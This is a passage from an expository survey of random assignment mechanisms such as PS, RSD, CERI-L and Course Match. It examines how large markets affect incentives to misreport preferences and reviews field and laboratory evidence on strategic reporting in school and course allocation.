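Nguyen and colleagues propose a condition that does not rely on these costs. It applies to mechanisms that collect rankings and make an extra random draw, ω, which selects the rule for turning reports into lotteries. Write t_i for agent i's true ranking, s_i for the list of everyone else's reports, and L^ω for the lottery under the rule that ω selects. The mechanism is uniformly strategyproof if, for every ε > 0, there is a market size beyond which, for all lists of rankings and all capacities,

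Pr_ω[L^ω(t_i, s_i) stochastically dominates L^ω(t′, s_i) for every agent i and every lie t′] ≥ 1 − ε.

This implies asymptotic strategy-proofness, and therefore SP-L. With probability at least 1 − ε, telling the truth gives an agent at least as high a chance of a top-k object as any lie. Otherwise, a lie can raise that chance by at most 1, so the advantage of lying, averaged over the draw, is at most ε. The converse fails because the last-choice rule is asymptotically strategy-proof, yet the agent it draws can always gain by lying.

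Like asymptotic strategy-proofness, and unlike SP-L, the new condition fixes the other agents' reports. The probability is over ω alone.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their condition as making truth-telling a dominant strategy for all agents with probability near 1. The formula guarantees only that, after most draws, no agent could have gained by lying, given the reports the others actually submitted. This is weaker than dominance because, under the same draw, an agent might gain by lying if the others submitted different reports.

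The condition also does not make truthful reporting exactly optimal before the draw. Suppose a mechanism runs the last-choice rule with probability 1/n and RSD otherwise. It is uniformly strategyproof, because truthful reporting is optimal for everyone whenever RSD runs. But if RSD never gives students either of their two worst schools, swapping those two in the report does no harm under RSD and helps if the last-choice rule runs. Every student then has a reason to lie before the draw, in every finite market. Nguyen and colleagues find the same defect in SP-L, and a designer who wants to dismiss such tiny gains must again appeal to the effort of strategising.

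### CERI-L and its random grid

Nguyen and colleagues designed a mechanism, CERI-L, to meet the new condition. Like CERI-S, it gives every agent the same distribution of random budgets and sets a single list of prices, but it computes the prices from rounded data. A type is a ranking of the objects or bundles. Let τ be the number of possible types, and let λ be a whole number called the step. The mechanism works as follows.

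1. For each type, draw a whole number z between 1 and λ, with every value equally likely. The grid lines for that type are at 0, z, z + λ, z + 2λ and so on.
2. Collect the agents' rankings and count how many report each type.
3. Round each count up to the next grid line.
4. Find prices at which the expected demand of this rounded population fits the true capacities.
5. Draw budgets for the real agents, and give each agent the best bundle they can afford at those prices.

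If an agent's lie doesn't change any of the rounded counts, it doesn't change the prices either, so reporting truthfully is optimal whatever the agent's utilities. Rounding up also ensures that the real agents' expected demand never exceeds capacity. When each agent receives one object and budgets are uniform between 0 and 1, the mechanism amounts to running PS on the rounded counts.

### Choosing the step

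In the two-school market with 3,600 students and 600 seats at each school, 2,400 students rank A first and 1,200 rank B first. The step is 120.

If z is 50, the lines nearest A's count of 2,400 are at 2,330 and 2,450, so the count rounds up to 2,450. If one student switches to or from A, the count becomes 2,401 or 2,399, and both also round up to 2,450. A switch to A changes its rounded count only if there is a line at exactly 2,400, and a switch away from A only if there is one at 2,399. Two of the 120 possible values of z put a line at one of those points, so the probability that one student could change A's rounded count is 1.7%. With a step of 10, it would be 20%. The lines have to be random because, if they were fixed, some markets would always lie next to one.

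Rounding counts in wide steps wastes seats. Suppose the count for B rounds up from 1,200 to 1,230. The mechanism then sets prices for 3,680 students, 80 more than there are. Each student gets a seat with probability 1,200/3,680, or 0.326, instead of 0.333. On average, 26 seats stay empty even though every student without a seat would take one.

The table shows the trade-off in this market, taking both counts into account.

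| Step | Chance that some student could change a rounded count | Average number of empty seats, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 12 | 31% | 4 |
| 120 | 3.3% | 38 |
| 1,200 | 0.3% | 290 |

A step of 1 means no rounding, so the mechanism is ordinally efficient but any student might be able to influence prices.

### What the theorem guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues set the step at τ√n, rounded down, which gives 120 in the example. They prove that CERI-L is then envy-free and asymptotically ordinally efficient, and they present a proof that it is uniformly strategyproof. For each type, they bound the chance that the count is within one of a grid line by 3/λ. These bounds add up to at most 3/√n, regardless of the number of types. That is 5% with 3,600 agents and 1% with 90,000.

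The efficiency guarantee does depend on it. Here the agents' types are i.i.d. draws from some distribution, and the result holds for every position of the grid. With probability near 1 in a large market, the assignment is ordinally efficient for capacities within a small percentage of the true ones. Let p be the probability of the rarest type that can occur. The proof calls for a market of at least

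(8τ)² / (ε²p²)

agents, where ε is both the allowed error in capacities and the allowed chance of failure. With two types, p = 1/3 and ε = 0.1, that is 230,400 agents. This number is sufficient but not necessary.

With more types, the waste becomes severe. Five schools allow 120 strict rankings, so a district with 10,000 students would use a step of 12,000, which is more than its number of students. If at least one student reports each ranking, the mechanism rounds each count up by about 6,000 on average and sets prices for roughly 730,000 students. In a district with one seat per student, about 99% of the seats would stay empty.

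A narrower step would waste less but give students more influence. The chance that someone can change a rounded count is about 2τ/λ when that number is small, and the ratio of fictional to real students averages about τλ/(2n). Their product is τ²/n, so no step makes both small unless n is much larger than τ². With 120 types, reducing both to 1% takes 144 million students.

The incentive proof also has a gap because the calculation of 3/λ ignores the grid line at 0, which each type has wherever z falls. Suppose Dana is the only student in the two-school market who prefers A. If she reports truthfully, the count of students who rank A first rounds up from 1 to z. If she claims to prefer B, that count stays at 0, and the count for B almost always rounds to the same number as before. The mechanism then sets prices for fewer students, so Dana has a better chance of a seat. For nearly every grid,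 she gains by lying if she values the two schools almost equally. Uniform strategyproofness must hold for all lists of rankings, including this one, so CERI-L as described does not satisfy it.

Removing the line at 0 would solve the problem, because the count for A would round up to z whether or not Dana told the truth. But the mechanism would then set prices for fictional students of types that nobody reported, which wastes more seats. This matters most for course schedules, where possible rankings far outnumber students and most types have no reports.

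Like CERI-S, CERI-L is only approximately feasible. If the largest bundle contains Δ objects, it may assign up to Δ − 1 more copies of an object than are available, so there is no excess when agents receive one object each. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the designer can avoid any excess by holding back up to Δ − 1 copies of each object before computing prices.

*How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (Highsmith, 2026) adapts the approach to agents who arrive over time and must be matched immediately, such as children who need emergency host homes. Agents may be indifferent between several objects, so the mechanism randomises prices instead of budgets. Highsmith describes the mechanism as strategy-proof with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of arrivals per period grows.

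### Keeping incentives exact and relaxing something else

A designer can also keep truthful reporting exactly optimal and let other properties hold only approximately. For combinatorial auctions, *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* constructs a mechanism that is feasible and exactly incentive compatible ex post in finite markets, but efficient and envy-free only asymptotically.

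*Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) studies a designer who assigns tasks, such as a hospital dividing cases among doctors. The hospital wants to use what it knows about each doctor's performance, but every doctor has a right to keep their current workload. The paper's mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof, meaning the worst outcome from following the intended strategy is at least as good as the best outcome from any other choice.

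Suppose there are two kinds of cases, A and B. The hospital might let each doctor choose between two trades. They can take on A cases and lose one B case for each, or give up A cases and gain two B cases for each. A doctor who finds an A case easier than a B case wants the first trade, and one who finds an A case harder than two B cases wants the second. No doctor wants both, and those who want neither keep their current workload. The hospital then decides how much of each chosen trade to carry out, possibly none. The trade a doctor chooses can never leave them worse off, and the one they reject could never have helped, so the choice is obvious without any knowledge of the other doctors.

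Deciding which trades to offer is harder, because the cases one doctor gives up must go to another. Valenzuela-Stookey simplifies this by requiring only that the market clear on average, meaning that the expected number of assigned cases of each kind equals the number available. The hospital can then work out much of each doctor's menu separately. When it uses these menus with real doctors, it carries out only trades that leave every case assigned to exactly one doctor. If the market grows by replication, with preferences drawn anew for each copy of a doctor, the cost per copy approaches that of the best obviously strategy-proof mechanism of this kind. The approximation affects how well the hospital meets its objective but not the doctors' incentives, which remain exact in a market of any size.

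## Markets with few copies of each object

Most large-market results for PS and RSD assume that a market grows by adding copies of the same objects, but many markets grow by adding new objects. When a university builds a dormitory, students may not regard its rooms as copies of existing ones. Manea points out in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (2009) that even if two rooms have the same rent and size, students may care about the floor, light, noise or distance to the nearest kitchen. A city can likewise make room for more pupils by opening small schools or specialised programmes. Such markets may have thousands of agents and only a few copies of each object.

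SP-L does not cover markets with few copies of each object. Its definition fixes the lists of object types and payoff types while the number of agents grows, so it does not apply to a housing mechanism in which the number of distinct rooms grows too. Ten distinct rooms already allow about 3.6 million strict rankings, and each new room multiplies that number. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge this limitation for matching and note that other work on large matching markets does not require a finite list of types. They suggest extending SP-L to infinite sets of types with some measure of how close two types are. For housing, such an extension might treat two very similar rooms almost as copies, but it would not help if students saw every room as different.

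### A gain that does not shrink

PS satisfies SP-L, but its incentives need not improve when a market grows by adding new objects rather than more copies of existing ones. Suppose every building in a housing market has three different rooms, a, b and c, and exactly three students prefer all of its rooms to any room elsewhere. Under PS, these students eat only their own building's rooms, which last until time 1, so the other buildings have no effect on them.

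Erin's true ranking of her building's rooms is a, b, c. She knows that both of her rivals rank b first, and thinks each is equally likely to rank a or c second. The table shows what she gets from telling the truth and from ranking b first.

| Rivals' second choices | Probability | Erin's lottery: truth | Erin's lottery: lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both a | 1/4 | 2/3 a, 1/3 c | 1/3 a, 1/3 b, 1/3 c |
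| One a, one c | 1/2 | 3/4 a, 1/4 c | 1/2 a, 1/3 b, 1/6 c |
| Both c | 1/4 | a for certain | 2/3 a, 1/3 b |

On average, Erin has a 19/24 chance of getting a if she tells the truth, and a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of b if she lies. If a is worth 1, b is worth v and c is worth nothing, she gains v/3 − 7/24 by lying, which is positive when v is above 7/8. With v = 0.95, the gain is 0.025, whether the university has ten buildings or ten thousand. The gain would hardly change if Erin also gave every other ranking a tiny probability.

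More copies of each kind of room would remove most of this gain. Suppose the market has only three kinds of room, and Erin holds the same belief about each of the other students. With ten rooms of each kind and 30 students, she can gain at most 0.006 on average from this lie, even if v is almost 1. With 100 rooms of each kind and 300 students, the upper bound is 0.0006. In the market with separate buildings, the bound is 0.042 at every size, because each student always has just two rivals.

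### RSD with many different objects

RSD is also usually inefficient in large markets that grow by adding new objects rather than more copies of existing ones. Manea considers n agents with strict preferences and n different objects, with one copy of each. As n grows, the share of possible preference profiles at which RSD is ordinally efficient goes to zero.

The proof works by finding a loop of trades. Manea calls an object special if every ex post efficient assignment gives it to someone who ranks it first. If no object is special, then for any object, RSD gives a positive chance of it to some agent who prefers another. RSD also gives a positive chance of that agent's favourite object to someone who prefers a different one, and so on. Because there are finitely many objects, this chain must eventually return to one it has already passed. The agents on the resulting loop can then trade small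 probability shares around it, and all of them gain.

It remains to show that special objects become rare. With random rankings, only one agent on average ranks a given room first, but many rank it near the top. If most other agents choose before this group, someone in the group will usually find that the few rooms they prefer are gone and take this one, so the room is not special.

Most real students want cheap, spacious rooms, so some rankings are more likely than others. Manea therefore gives each object a popularity weight. An agent's first choice is drawn with probabilities proportional to the weights, the second choice is drawn the same way from the remaining objects, and so on. The probability that RSD is ordinally efficient still goes to zero if the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest stays below a fixed bound. The ratio can even grow with the market, as long as it grows more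 slowly than n raised to some power below 1/5. Some such limit is necessary, because RSD is ordinally efficient when all agents have the same ranking. The result extends to markets where each object has a constant number of copies while the number of objects grows. Manea applies it to school systems in which each school has far fewer seats than there are schools.

Even when the number of copies of each object grows and the set of object types stays fixed, RSD can be inefficient with probability approaching 1. Manea considers m equally large schools, each s times as popular as the next. In a large market, RSD is almost surely inefficient if s is at most m − 2, and almost surely efficient if s is above m − 1. With ten schools, the inefficiency result applies unless each school is more than eight times as popular as the next. RSD is also almost surely inefficient if every school's capacity is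 proportional to its popularity, although nearly all students then get their first choice. For example, if 4,000 students apply to four equally popular schools with 1,000 seats each, random variation in demand leaves only one or two per cent without their favourite. A possible trade among a few of these students is enough to make the assignment inefficient.

This is consistent with PS and RSD converging as the number of copies grows, because the waste is then common but small. With few copies, the two mechanisms may not converge for any agent, even in a large market. In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's four-agent example, RSD gives each agent a 1/12 chance of getting the less preferred of their top two objects, while PS gives them no chance of getting it. If a housing market consists of 10,000 such groups, each interested only in its own four rooms, all 40,000 agents still face that 1/12 chance under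 RSD.

That market is artificial, and Manea leaves open how large the loss usually is, but cites some evidence from real data. In Pathak's comparison for New York City, about 50% of students got a lottery under PS that stochastically dominated their lottery under RSD, and the reverse was true for about 6%. For the others, a student's ranking alone is not enough to tell which lottery is better.

### How much a lie can gain under PS

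Even with few copies of each object, the gain from lying under PS is bounded in markets of every size. Wang and colleagues measure this gain as the ratio of an agent's utility from the best lie to their utility from the truth. If utilities are between 0 and 1 and there are at least as many agents as objects, this ratio is at most 3/2. Since no agent's utility can exceed 1, the difference between the two utilities is at most 1/3.

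The proof uses the fact that an agent's expected utility is a weighted sum of the agent's chances of getting a top-k object, with one term for each k. The ratio for the whole sum is an average of the ratios for the separate terms, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst case is therefore an agent who values the top k objects, for some k, at almost 1 and all others at almost 0.

A truthful agent of this kind eats valuable objects without a break until they all run out at some time T, so its utility is about T. If the agent leaves the market, the valuable objects last until a later time T*. No lie can give the agent a utility above T*, because these objects cannot last longer when the agent helps to eat them. It would be enough to show that T* is at most 3T/2.

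The bound is easy to prove if T is below 1/2. Two agents need at least half a unit of time to finish an object, so at least two other agents must be eating each valuable object the agent eats at the end. If the agent is absent, those two can finish its share in half the time it would have spent on it. If T is at least 2/3, the bound holds because utility cannot exceed 1.

Between 1/2 and 2/3, the agent may share one valuable object with only one rival. Wang and colleagues consider two cases. If other agents move to that object after the agent leaves it, they shorten the delay enough to keep T* within 3T/2. If they do not, the agent has to split the rest of the object with the rival, and directly calculating what the agent can get by lying gives the same bound.

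An example from the paper shows that the bound cannot be lower. Agents 1 and 2 rank n objects in numerical order, while the others rank object 2 first, then object 3 and so on, with object 1 last. Agent 1 values only the first n/2 − 1 objects. With ten agents, these are objects 1 to 4. If agent 1 is truthful, agents 1 and 2 share object 1 until time 1/2, by which time the other eight have finished objects 2, 3 and 4. Agent 1's utility is 1/2. If agent 1 instead ranks objects 2, 3 and 4 ahead of object 1, those three run out at time 1/3. Only agent 2 has been eating object 1, and two thirds of it is left. Agent 1 gets half of that, for a total utility of 2/3.

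The table shows how much agent 1 gains from this lie as the market grows in two ways. In the middle column, each new agent brings a new object. In the last column, there are always ten object types, and the number of copies of each type grows in proportion to the number of agents with each ranking.

| Agents | Gain with one copy of each object | Gain with ten object types |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
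| 100 | 0.242 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.0002 |

With one copy of each object, the gain rises towards 1/4 and the ratio towards 3/2, but with ten object types the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

The lie requires detailed knowledge of the other reports, and typical gains are much smaller. Wang and colleagues simulated markets with 8 to 20 agents and as many objects, drawing 10,000 sets of random rankings for each size. One agent valued between two and six of the objects, knew all the other reports and tried every order of the valuable objects. The best order raised the agent's utility by 2% to 6% on average. For a given number of valuable objects, the average percentage gain rose with market size, so the simulations gave no sign that a larger market alone removes the incentive to lie. But every ranking was equally likely, and by Dasgupta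 and Mishra's result for uniform priors, an agent who knew only that distribution would have gained nothing by lying.

The bound is weaker if agents can each receive several objects, and Li and colleagues' bound for that case approaches 2 as the number of agents grows. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, extend the question to groups of agents. SP-L covers only misreports by a single agent, so even with many copies of each object it would not limit what a group can gain by coordinating its reports.

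### Finding a profitable lie

Even when an agent could gain by lying, the best lie can be hard to find. *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2015) proves that finding the report with the highest expected utility under PS is NP-hard, even for an agent who knows all the other reports, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time in every large market. The paper also gives a fast method for two agents with any utilities, using a connection between PS and procedures in which agents take turns picking objects.

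The difficulty of finding the best lie depends on the number of object types. With five schools, an agent can run PS once for each of the 120 possible rankings and choose the best, however many students there are. With 20 different rooms, there are about 2.4 billion billion rankings. This difficulty offers some protection in the markets where SP-L offers none. The protection is limited because NP-hardness applies only to finding the best lie in the hardest cases, and an agent may be content with a good lie that is easy to find, such as Erin's swap of her top two rooms.

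Aziz and colleagues also found in simulations that the share of preference profiles in which at least one agent could gain by lying rose with the number of houses per agent, to a maximum of around 99%. Wang and colleagues report that Hadi Hosseini, Kate Larson and Robin Cohen also found in experiments that some agent can almost always gain. These figures count a profile even if only one agent can gain a tiny amount, so they do not show that the gains are large enough to make lying worthwhile.

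They also depend on agents receiving more than one object each. Suppose two agents share four objects, and PS continues until they have eaten everything. Agent 1 ranks them a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. If both are truthful, agent 1 gets all of a and half each of c and d. If agent 1 instead ranks b first, it gets half of b, all of a and half of d. The lie replaces half of c with half of b, which is better under any utilities. As Mennle and Seuken recall, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that when each agent receives only one object, no lie gives a lottery that stochastically dominates the truthful one. This weaker form of strategy-proofness holds in every such market, even with single copies.

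### What happens when agents do lie

If some agents lie, PS is efficient and envy-free only for the reported preferences. Other agents may then want to change their reports too. *Strategic aspects of the probabilistic serial rule for the allocation of goods* (2014) shows that these best replies can cycle forever. Wang and colleagues note that an equilibrium without random reports always exists, but is intractable to find in general. Agents in a small market may therefore have trouble settling on one.

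Özgün Ekici and Onur Kesten found that equilibrium play does not restore the good properties of PS either. In one of their examples, five students compete for one seat at each of two schools, a and b. Students 1 and 2 prefer a to b, students 3 and 4 prefer b to a, and student 5 wants only b. If everyone is truthful, student 1 gets a with probability 5/12. By ranking b first, student 1 gets b with probability 1/4 and a with probability 3/16. This raises student 1's total chance of a seat from 5/12 to 7/16, and student 1 benefits if b is worth more than 11/12 as much as a.

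Suppose b is worth 14/15 as much as a to student 1, while the other students value their first choice far more than any other object. Then every equilibrium without random reports leads to the same assignment as student 1's lie. Students 1 and 3 would both gain by trading some of student 1's chance of b for some of student 3's chance of a, so the assignment is not ordinally efficient. Student 1 also envies student 2, who gets a with probability 7/16. The final lottery could give b to student 1 and a to student 3, who would both want to swap, and truthful RSD never produces such an outcome.

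Extra copies matter in this example too. With two seats at each school and two students of each kind, student 1 would do better to tell the truth, because the lie helps only if b is worth more than 23/24 as much as a.

### How large is large

A designer who wants to know whether PS is safe in a particular market should therefore look at the number of copies of each object as well as the number of agents. For an agent whose values for m schools rise in equal steps from the value of no seat, the earlier sufficient condition for exact truthfulness under PS requires m² + m + 1 seats at each school. This requirement rises from 31 seats with five schools to 421 with 20 and 10,101 with 100. The true thresholds may be far lower, but a district cannot assume that adding schools along with students makes PS safer.

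Mennle and Seuken describe their degree of strategyproofness as a measure of the incentives under PS in any given finite market. With few object types, a computer can calculate it exactly by checking every lie against every possible set of reports. Under an anonymous mechanism, only the number of reports of each ranking matters. With three object types and 30 agents, the other 29 agents can produce 278,256 different sets of counts, which is manageable. With five object types, the number exceeds 10^30.

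Simulation works in larger markets and is closer to the interim view in SP-L. The designer draws the other agents' reports from a plausible distribution, such as last year's rankings, and compares an agent's average utility from reporting truthfully with that from a lie. With utilities between 0 and 1, 10,000 independent draws estimate the average gain from lying with a standard error of at most 0.01. If the designer tries many lies and keeps the one that looks best, its apparent gain will tend to be too high, so the designer needs new draws to estimate it. The result holds only for the distribution and the lies the designer tried. Last year's rankings may be strategic, and a new school may change demand, so it makes sense to try several distributions.

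Such checks still leave room for judgement, and Azevedo and Budish concede that theory rarely settles the matter. They compare the decision to one economists make in other fields, where they model strategic behaviour explicitly for some markets and reasonably assume for others that people take prices as given.

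## How participants behave in large markets

SP-L is a condition on incentives, and people do not always respond to incentives. A parent may miss a chance to gain by misreporting, or may misreport when the truth would have led to a better result. Azevedo and Budish argue that SP-L is nevertheless a better guide than SP to which mechanisms cause problems in practice. Wherever they found evidence that misreporting had done serious harm in a large market, the mechanism failed SP-L as well as SP.

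### The field record

The evidence in their review comes from four kinds of market. In the bond auctions, "shading" means bidding less than one's true value.

| Market | Fails SP-L | Passes SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | Winners pay their own bids: considerable shading | Winners all pay the same price: negligible shading, even with 13 bidders |
| School seats | Boston: some families rank strategically, others waste their top places | PS and HZ: no field evidence |
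| Courses | Harvard draft and bidding points auction: students misreport, which lowers welfare | A-CEEI: in use at Wharton |
| Entry-level jobs | Priority matching: performs poorly | Deferred acceptance: performs well |

The bond auctions offer the clearest comparison because the two formats sell the same kind of good and differ only in what winners pay. A bidder who values a bond at $100 and expects it to clear at $95 can save money by bidding $96 instead of $100 if winners pay their own bids, but not if all winners pay the clearing price.

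Instability could also explain the evidence from job markets. Priority matching fills jobs in an order that depends on how highly each side ranks the other. It fails SP-L, but it also produces unstable matches, in which some worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Alvin Roth, who surveyed these markets, emphasises the instability, while Azevedo and Budish emphasise the incentives. Deferred acceptance avoids both problems, so its success doesn't show which one mattered. It is also exactly strategy-proof for the applicants, so their behaviour supports SP as much as SP-L.

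For random assignment, the most important gap in the table is that the review cites no field study of PS or HZ, the leading single-object mechanisms that are SP-L but not SP. It also discusses no evidence specific to the adaptive Boston mechanism, which is not SP-L. A lack of documented harm is weak evidence of safety when few people have used or studied a mechanism. Azevedo and Budish themselves describe the record for SP-L mechanisms as positive "though incomplete".

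### Families in Boston

In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) examined how families behaved under the mechanism that the city voted to replace in 2005. They found that some parents paid close attention to the number of seats at each school. According to Azevedo and Budish's summary of the evidence, sophisticated parents ranked a relatively unpopular school high, while unsophisticated parents often used their top choices on popular schools they had no realistic chance of getting.

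A submitted ranking does not show whether the family was truthful, so evidence of strategic ranking has to be indirect. The evidence of mistakes is firmer because identifying them does not require knowing a family's true ranking, only assuming that it preferred a school on its list to no assignment. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues show that many students left without a school could have got one of their stated choices by using a different strategy. One such mistake is ranking a school second when it fills in the first round.

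These findings are consistent with the failure of SP-L. But many families missed the chance to gain by ranking strategically, and they bore much of the harm. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues used this to argue that strategy-proof mechanisms are fairer, an argument they say was critical in Boston's decision. The argument would not arise in a theory that assumes everyone misreports optimally.

### Students at Harvard Business School

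The evidence on Harvard's course draft is more direct, because Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon had data on both students' underlying preferences and the rankings they submitted. An early summary of their work, *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, reports that students overstated their preferences for popular courses, as the theory predicts, and that this increased congestion.

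The earlier example of the draft shows how such lies can lower welfare. Courses A, B, C and D each have room for two-thirds of the students. One-third of the students rank them A, B, C, D, one-third B, A, C, D, and one-third A, C, D, B. If everyone is truthful, all the students who rank A first get it. If the students who rank B first all claim to prefer A, everyone competes for A in the first round and one-third of each group misses it. The students who lied still get B, so they have a two-thirds chance of holding both A and B.

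Suppose a student's favourite course is worth 4 points, and the following choices are worth 3, 2 and 1. The lie raises the average score of the students who tell it from 6 to 6.67, and lowers the average in each of the other groups from 7 to 6.33. The average across all students falls from 6.67 to 6.44, because some students lose their favourite course so that others can have their second choice.

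Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, found that manipulation caused significant welfare losses at Harvard. According to Azevedo and Budish, students did worse than they would have if everyone had been truthful, and worse than if everyone had lied optimally. Some students therefore lied badly or missed useful lies, which casts doubt on predictions that rely on equilibrium play.

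Budish and Cantillon also found that welfare was higher under the draft, even with students manipulating it, than under its strategy-proof alternative, in which students choose whole schedules in random order. They attribute this to a link between fairness and welfare. The result complicates a simple ranking of mechanisms by their incentives.

A small example shows how such a link can arise. Two students each take two courses, and each of four courses has one seat. The first student values A at 10, B at 4, C at 3 and D at 0. The second values B at 10, A at 4, D at 3 and C at 0. If one student, picked at random, chooses a whole schedule first, that student takes A and B for a total of 14 and leaves the other with 3, so each expects 8.5. If they take turns choosing single courses, each gets their first and third choices, for a total of 13. The student who chooses a whole schedule first gains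 little from the second course, but the other student loses a great deal by not getting it.

So a mechanism can fail SP-L without being worse than every strategy-proof one. The Harvard evidence supports looking for a mechanism that shares courses as fairly as the draft does without rewarding the same misreporting. A-CEEI is one attempt, and Budish and Cantillon designed a new draft that reduces the harm from strategic behaviour.

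### Changing the number of participants

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Matching in the large*, varied market size in a laboratory, avoiding the many other differences between the cities and schools that field studies compare. Their subjects played students competing for school seats under either the Boston mechanism or deferred acceptance. When the number of students in each match rose from 4 to 40, truth-telling increased under deferred acceptance and decreased under Boston. Efficiency fell under both mechanisms, and deferred acceptance was more stable than Boston at both sizes.

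The result for Boston agrees with the theory, in which a larger market does not remove the reason to lie. Under deferred acceptance, telling the truth is a dominant strategy for students with either 4 or 40 participants, so a shrinking incentive to lie cannot explain the increase in truth-telling. The experiment did not test the kind of mechanism SP-L was designed for, such as PS, where some lies help in small markets but almost none do in large ones.

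Chen and colleagues then raised the number of participants to 4,000 by adding robots (computer players). When the robots were truthful, market size had no effect on how often people chose a best response, according to the working paper (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2017). With "empirical" robots, which left subjects uncertain about the others' strategies, people chose best responses more often in the larger market under both mechanisms. The researchers think this is probably because subjects could form more precise beliefs about what the others would do.

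A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose each of the other students independently ranks a certain school first with probability 1/2. The share who do so has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points with 3 other students, 8 points with 39, and 0.8 points with 3,999. The averaging that makes one student's influence negligible in a large market also makes each school's popularity easier to predict. Better predictions can help a student choose a profitable lie under the Boston mechanism, but they give the student no more reason to lie under deferred acceptance.

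### Lies that bring no benefit

The most relevant experiment for PS suggests that incentives don't fully explain misreporting. Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg (2014), in *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism*, put subjects in simple situations where, in theory, they had an incentive to misreport, and in others where they had none. Subjects did little misreporting where it was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each subject's misreport would be a best response to the others' reports, but a significant amount where it brought no benefit.

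The first finding is reassuring for small markets, because people may not notice the profitable lies that PS allows. The second is troubling for large ones. Adding copies of each object eliminates profitable lies for any given agent with strict preferences, but if people misreport because they misunderstand the mechanism, a larger market need not make them more truthful. Hugh-Jones and colleagues conclude that PS may have problems eliciting true preferences.

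Exact strategy-proofness does not eliminate such behaviour either. Azevedo and Budish cite survey evidence from Alex Rees-Jones that some doctors misreport their preferences in the US medical residency match, although truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for them. Rees-Jones attributes this partly to misunderstanding. In laboratory experiments, people also misreport under strategy-proof mechanisms, but significantly less often than under mechanisms that are easy to manipulate. They also misreport significantly less often when they can readily see why a mechanism is strategy-proof.

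This last finding gives designers a reason to consider how a mechanism is run as well as its incentives. Under RSD, a school could collect rankings and run the lottery on a computer, or call students one at a time and let each choose from what is left. The incentives are the same, but students choosing in person can see that taking a worse room gains them nothing. PS has no equally simple live version, because agents receive probability shares before a final lottery assigns the objects. Comparing RSD and PS only on possible gains from lying would miss this difference.

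Some misreports barely affect the outcome. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of empirical methods, describes work by Fack and colleagues on school systems that admit students by strict priority, where students may leave a school off their list if their chance of admission is too low to justify the cost of applying. For example, if a school would raise a student's utility by 0.5 and the chance of admission is one in a thousand, listing it is worth only 0.0005, so even a very small application cost would lead the student to omit it.

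The survey also describes equilibria in which students make errors of this kind, but as the market grows, the outcome approaches the one that truthful reports would produce, and almost every student gets their favourite among the schools that would admit them. The survey therefore advises researchers to estimate preferences by a more robust method than assuming that every submitted ranking is truthful. They can then assume truthful reports when simulating a policy.

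A district that wants to learn which schools families like should be equally careful. If students omit schools they consider out of reach, counts of first choices will understate demand for the most selective schools. The problem is probably smaller when a lottery decides admission, because few students can then be nearly certain they will be rejected.

### Course Match at Wharton

The best-known use of an SP-L mechanism for assignment is Course Match, a version of A-CEEI that replaced an auction that used artificial money at the Wharton School. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) reports on two semesters of full-scale use, each with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. Students submit their preferences shortly before the semester, and the software adds steps to A-CEEI so that no course exceeds its maximum enrolment.

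Wharton told students in its training manual to take prices as given, and answered the question "Doesn't it pay to think strategically?" with "NO!" According to Azevedo and Budish, administrators had worried about how easily students could manipulate the old auction, but they were not concerned about the difference between SP-L and exact SP.

The price-taking argument supports the manual's advice under A-CEEI, but it does not fully justify that advice for Course Match, which used the earlier commercial procedure. The last step of that procedure is not known to be SP-L.

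Surveys before and after the change showed large gains in students' satisfaction and in how fair they thought the process was. These gains are encouraging, but Wharton changed the assignment rule, the interface and the advice together, so any of these could have contributed. The surveys also did not measure whether students were truthful, and students may have followed the manual simply because the school told them to. That would still be a success for Wharton, but another school could not count on the same behaviour if it adopted the mechanism without the training.

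### Knowing one's preferences and reporting them

Even an honest student may be unable to describe their preferences accurately. There are about 43 billion ways to choose five courses from 350, ignoring timetable clashes. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) calls a complete ranking of all possible schedules impractical. Course Match therefore uses a simpler method: students give each course a base value and can add adjustments for pairs of courses that are worth more or less together than apart.

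Suppose a student values two finance courses at 60 and 55 but wants only one of them, so the pair is worth 70. To report this correctly, the student should enter an adjustment of −45. Without it, the software values the pair at 115 and ranks it above a finance course worth 60 and a marketing course worth 30, although the student would rather have the second pair. A student who leaves out the adjustment therefore submits a false report without trying to game the mechanism.

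Budish and Judd Kessler studied how well students use this language in a laboratory experiment with 25 courses. According to *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022), students gave base values to only half of the courses on average. They could have adjusted the values of 300 pairs of courses, but they made 1.08 adjustments on average, and the median was zero. The values they entered were also inaccurate. Both the omissions and the inaccuracies lowered welfare, and where students would have preferred another schedule, the median difference in utility was 13%.

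These errors look larger than the gains available from strategic lies. Before Budish and colleagues closed the gap described earlier, they tested their new A-CEEI algorithm with a computer search for profitable lies against randomly drawn classmates. The search found one for only 11 students across three schools, with an average gain of 4.7%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, since one comes from laboratory choices and the other from simulations, but they suggest that students have more to gain from describing their preferences carefully than from looking for a useful lie.

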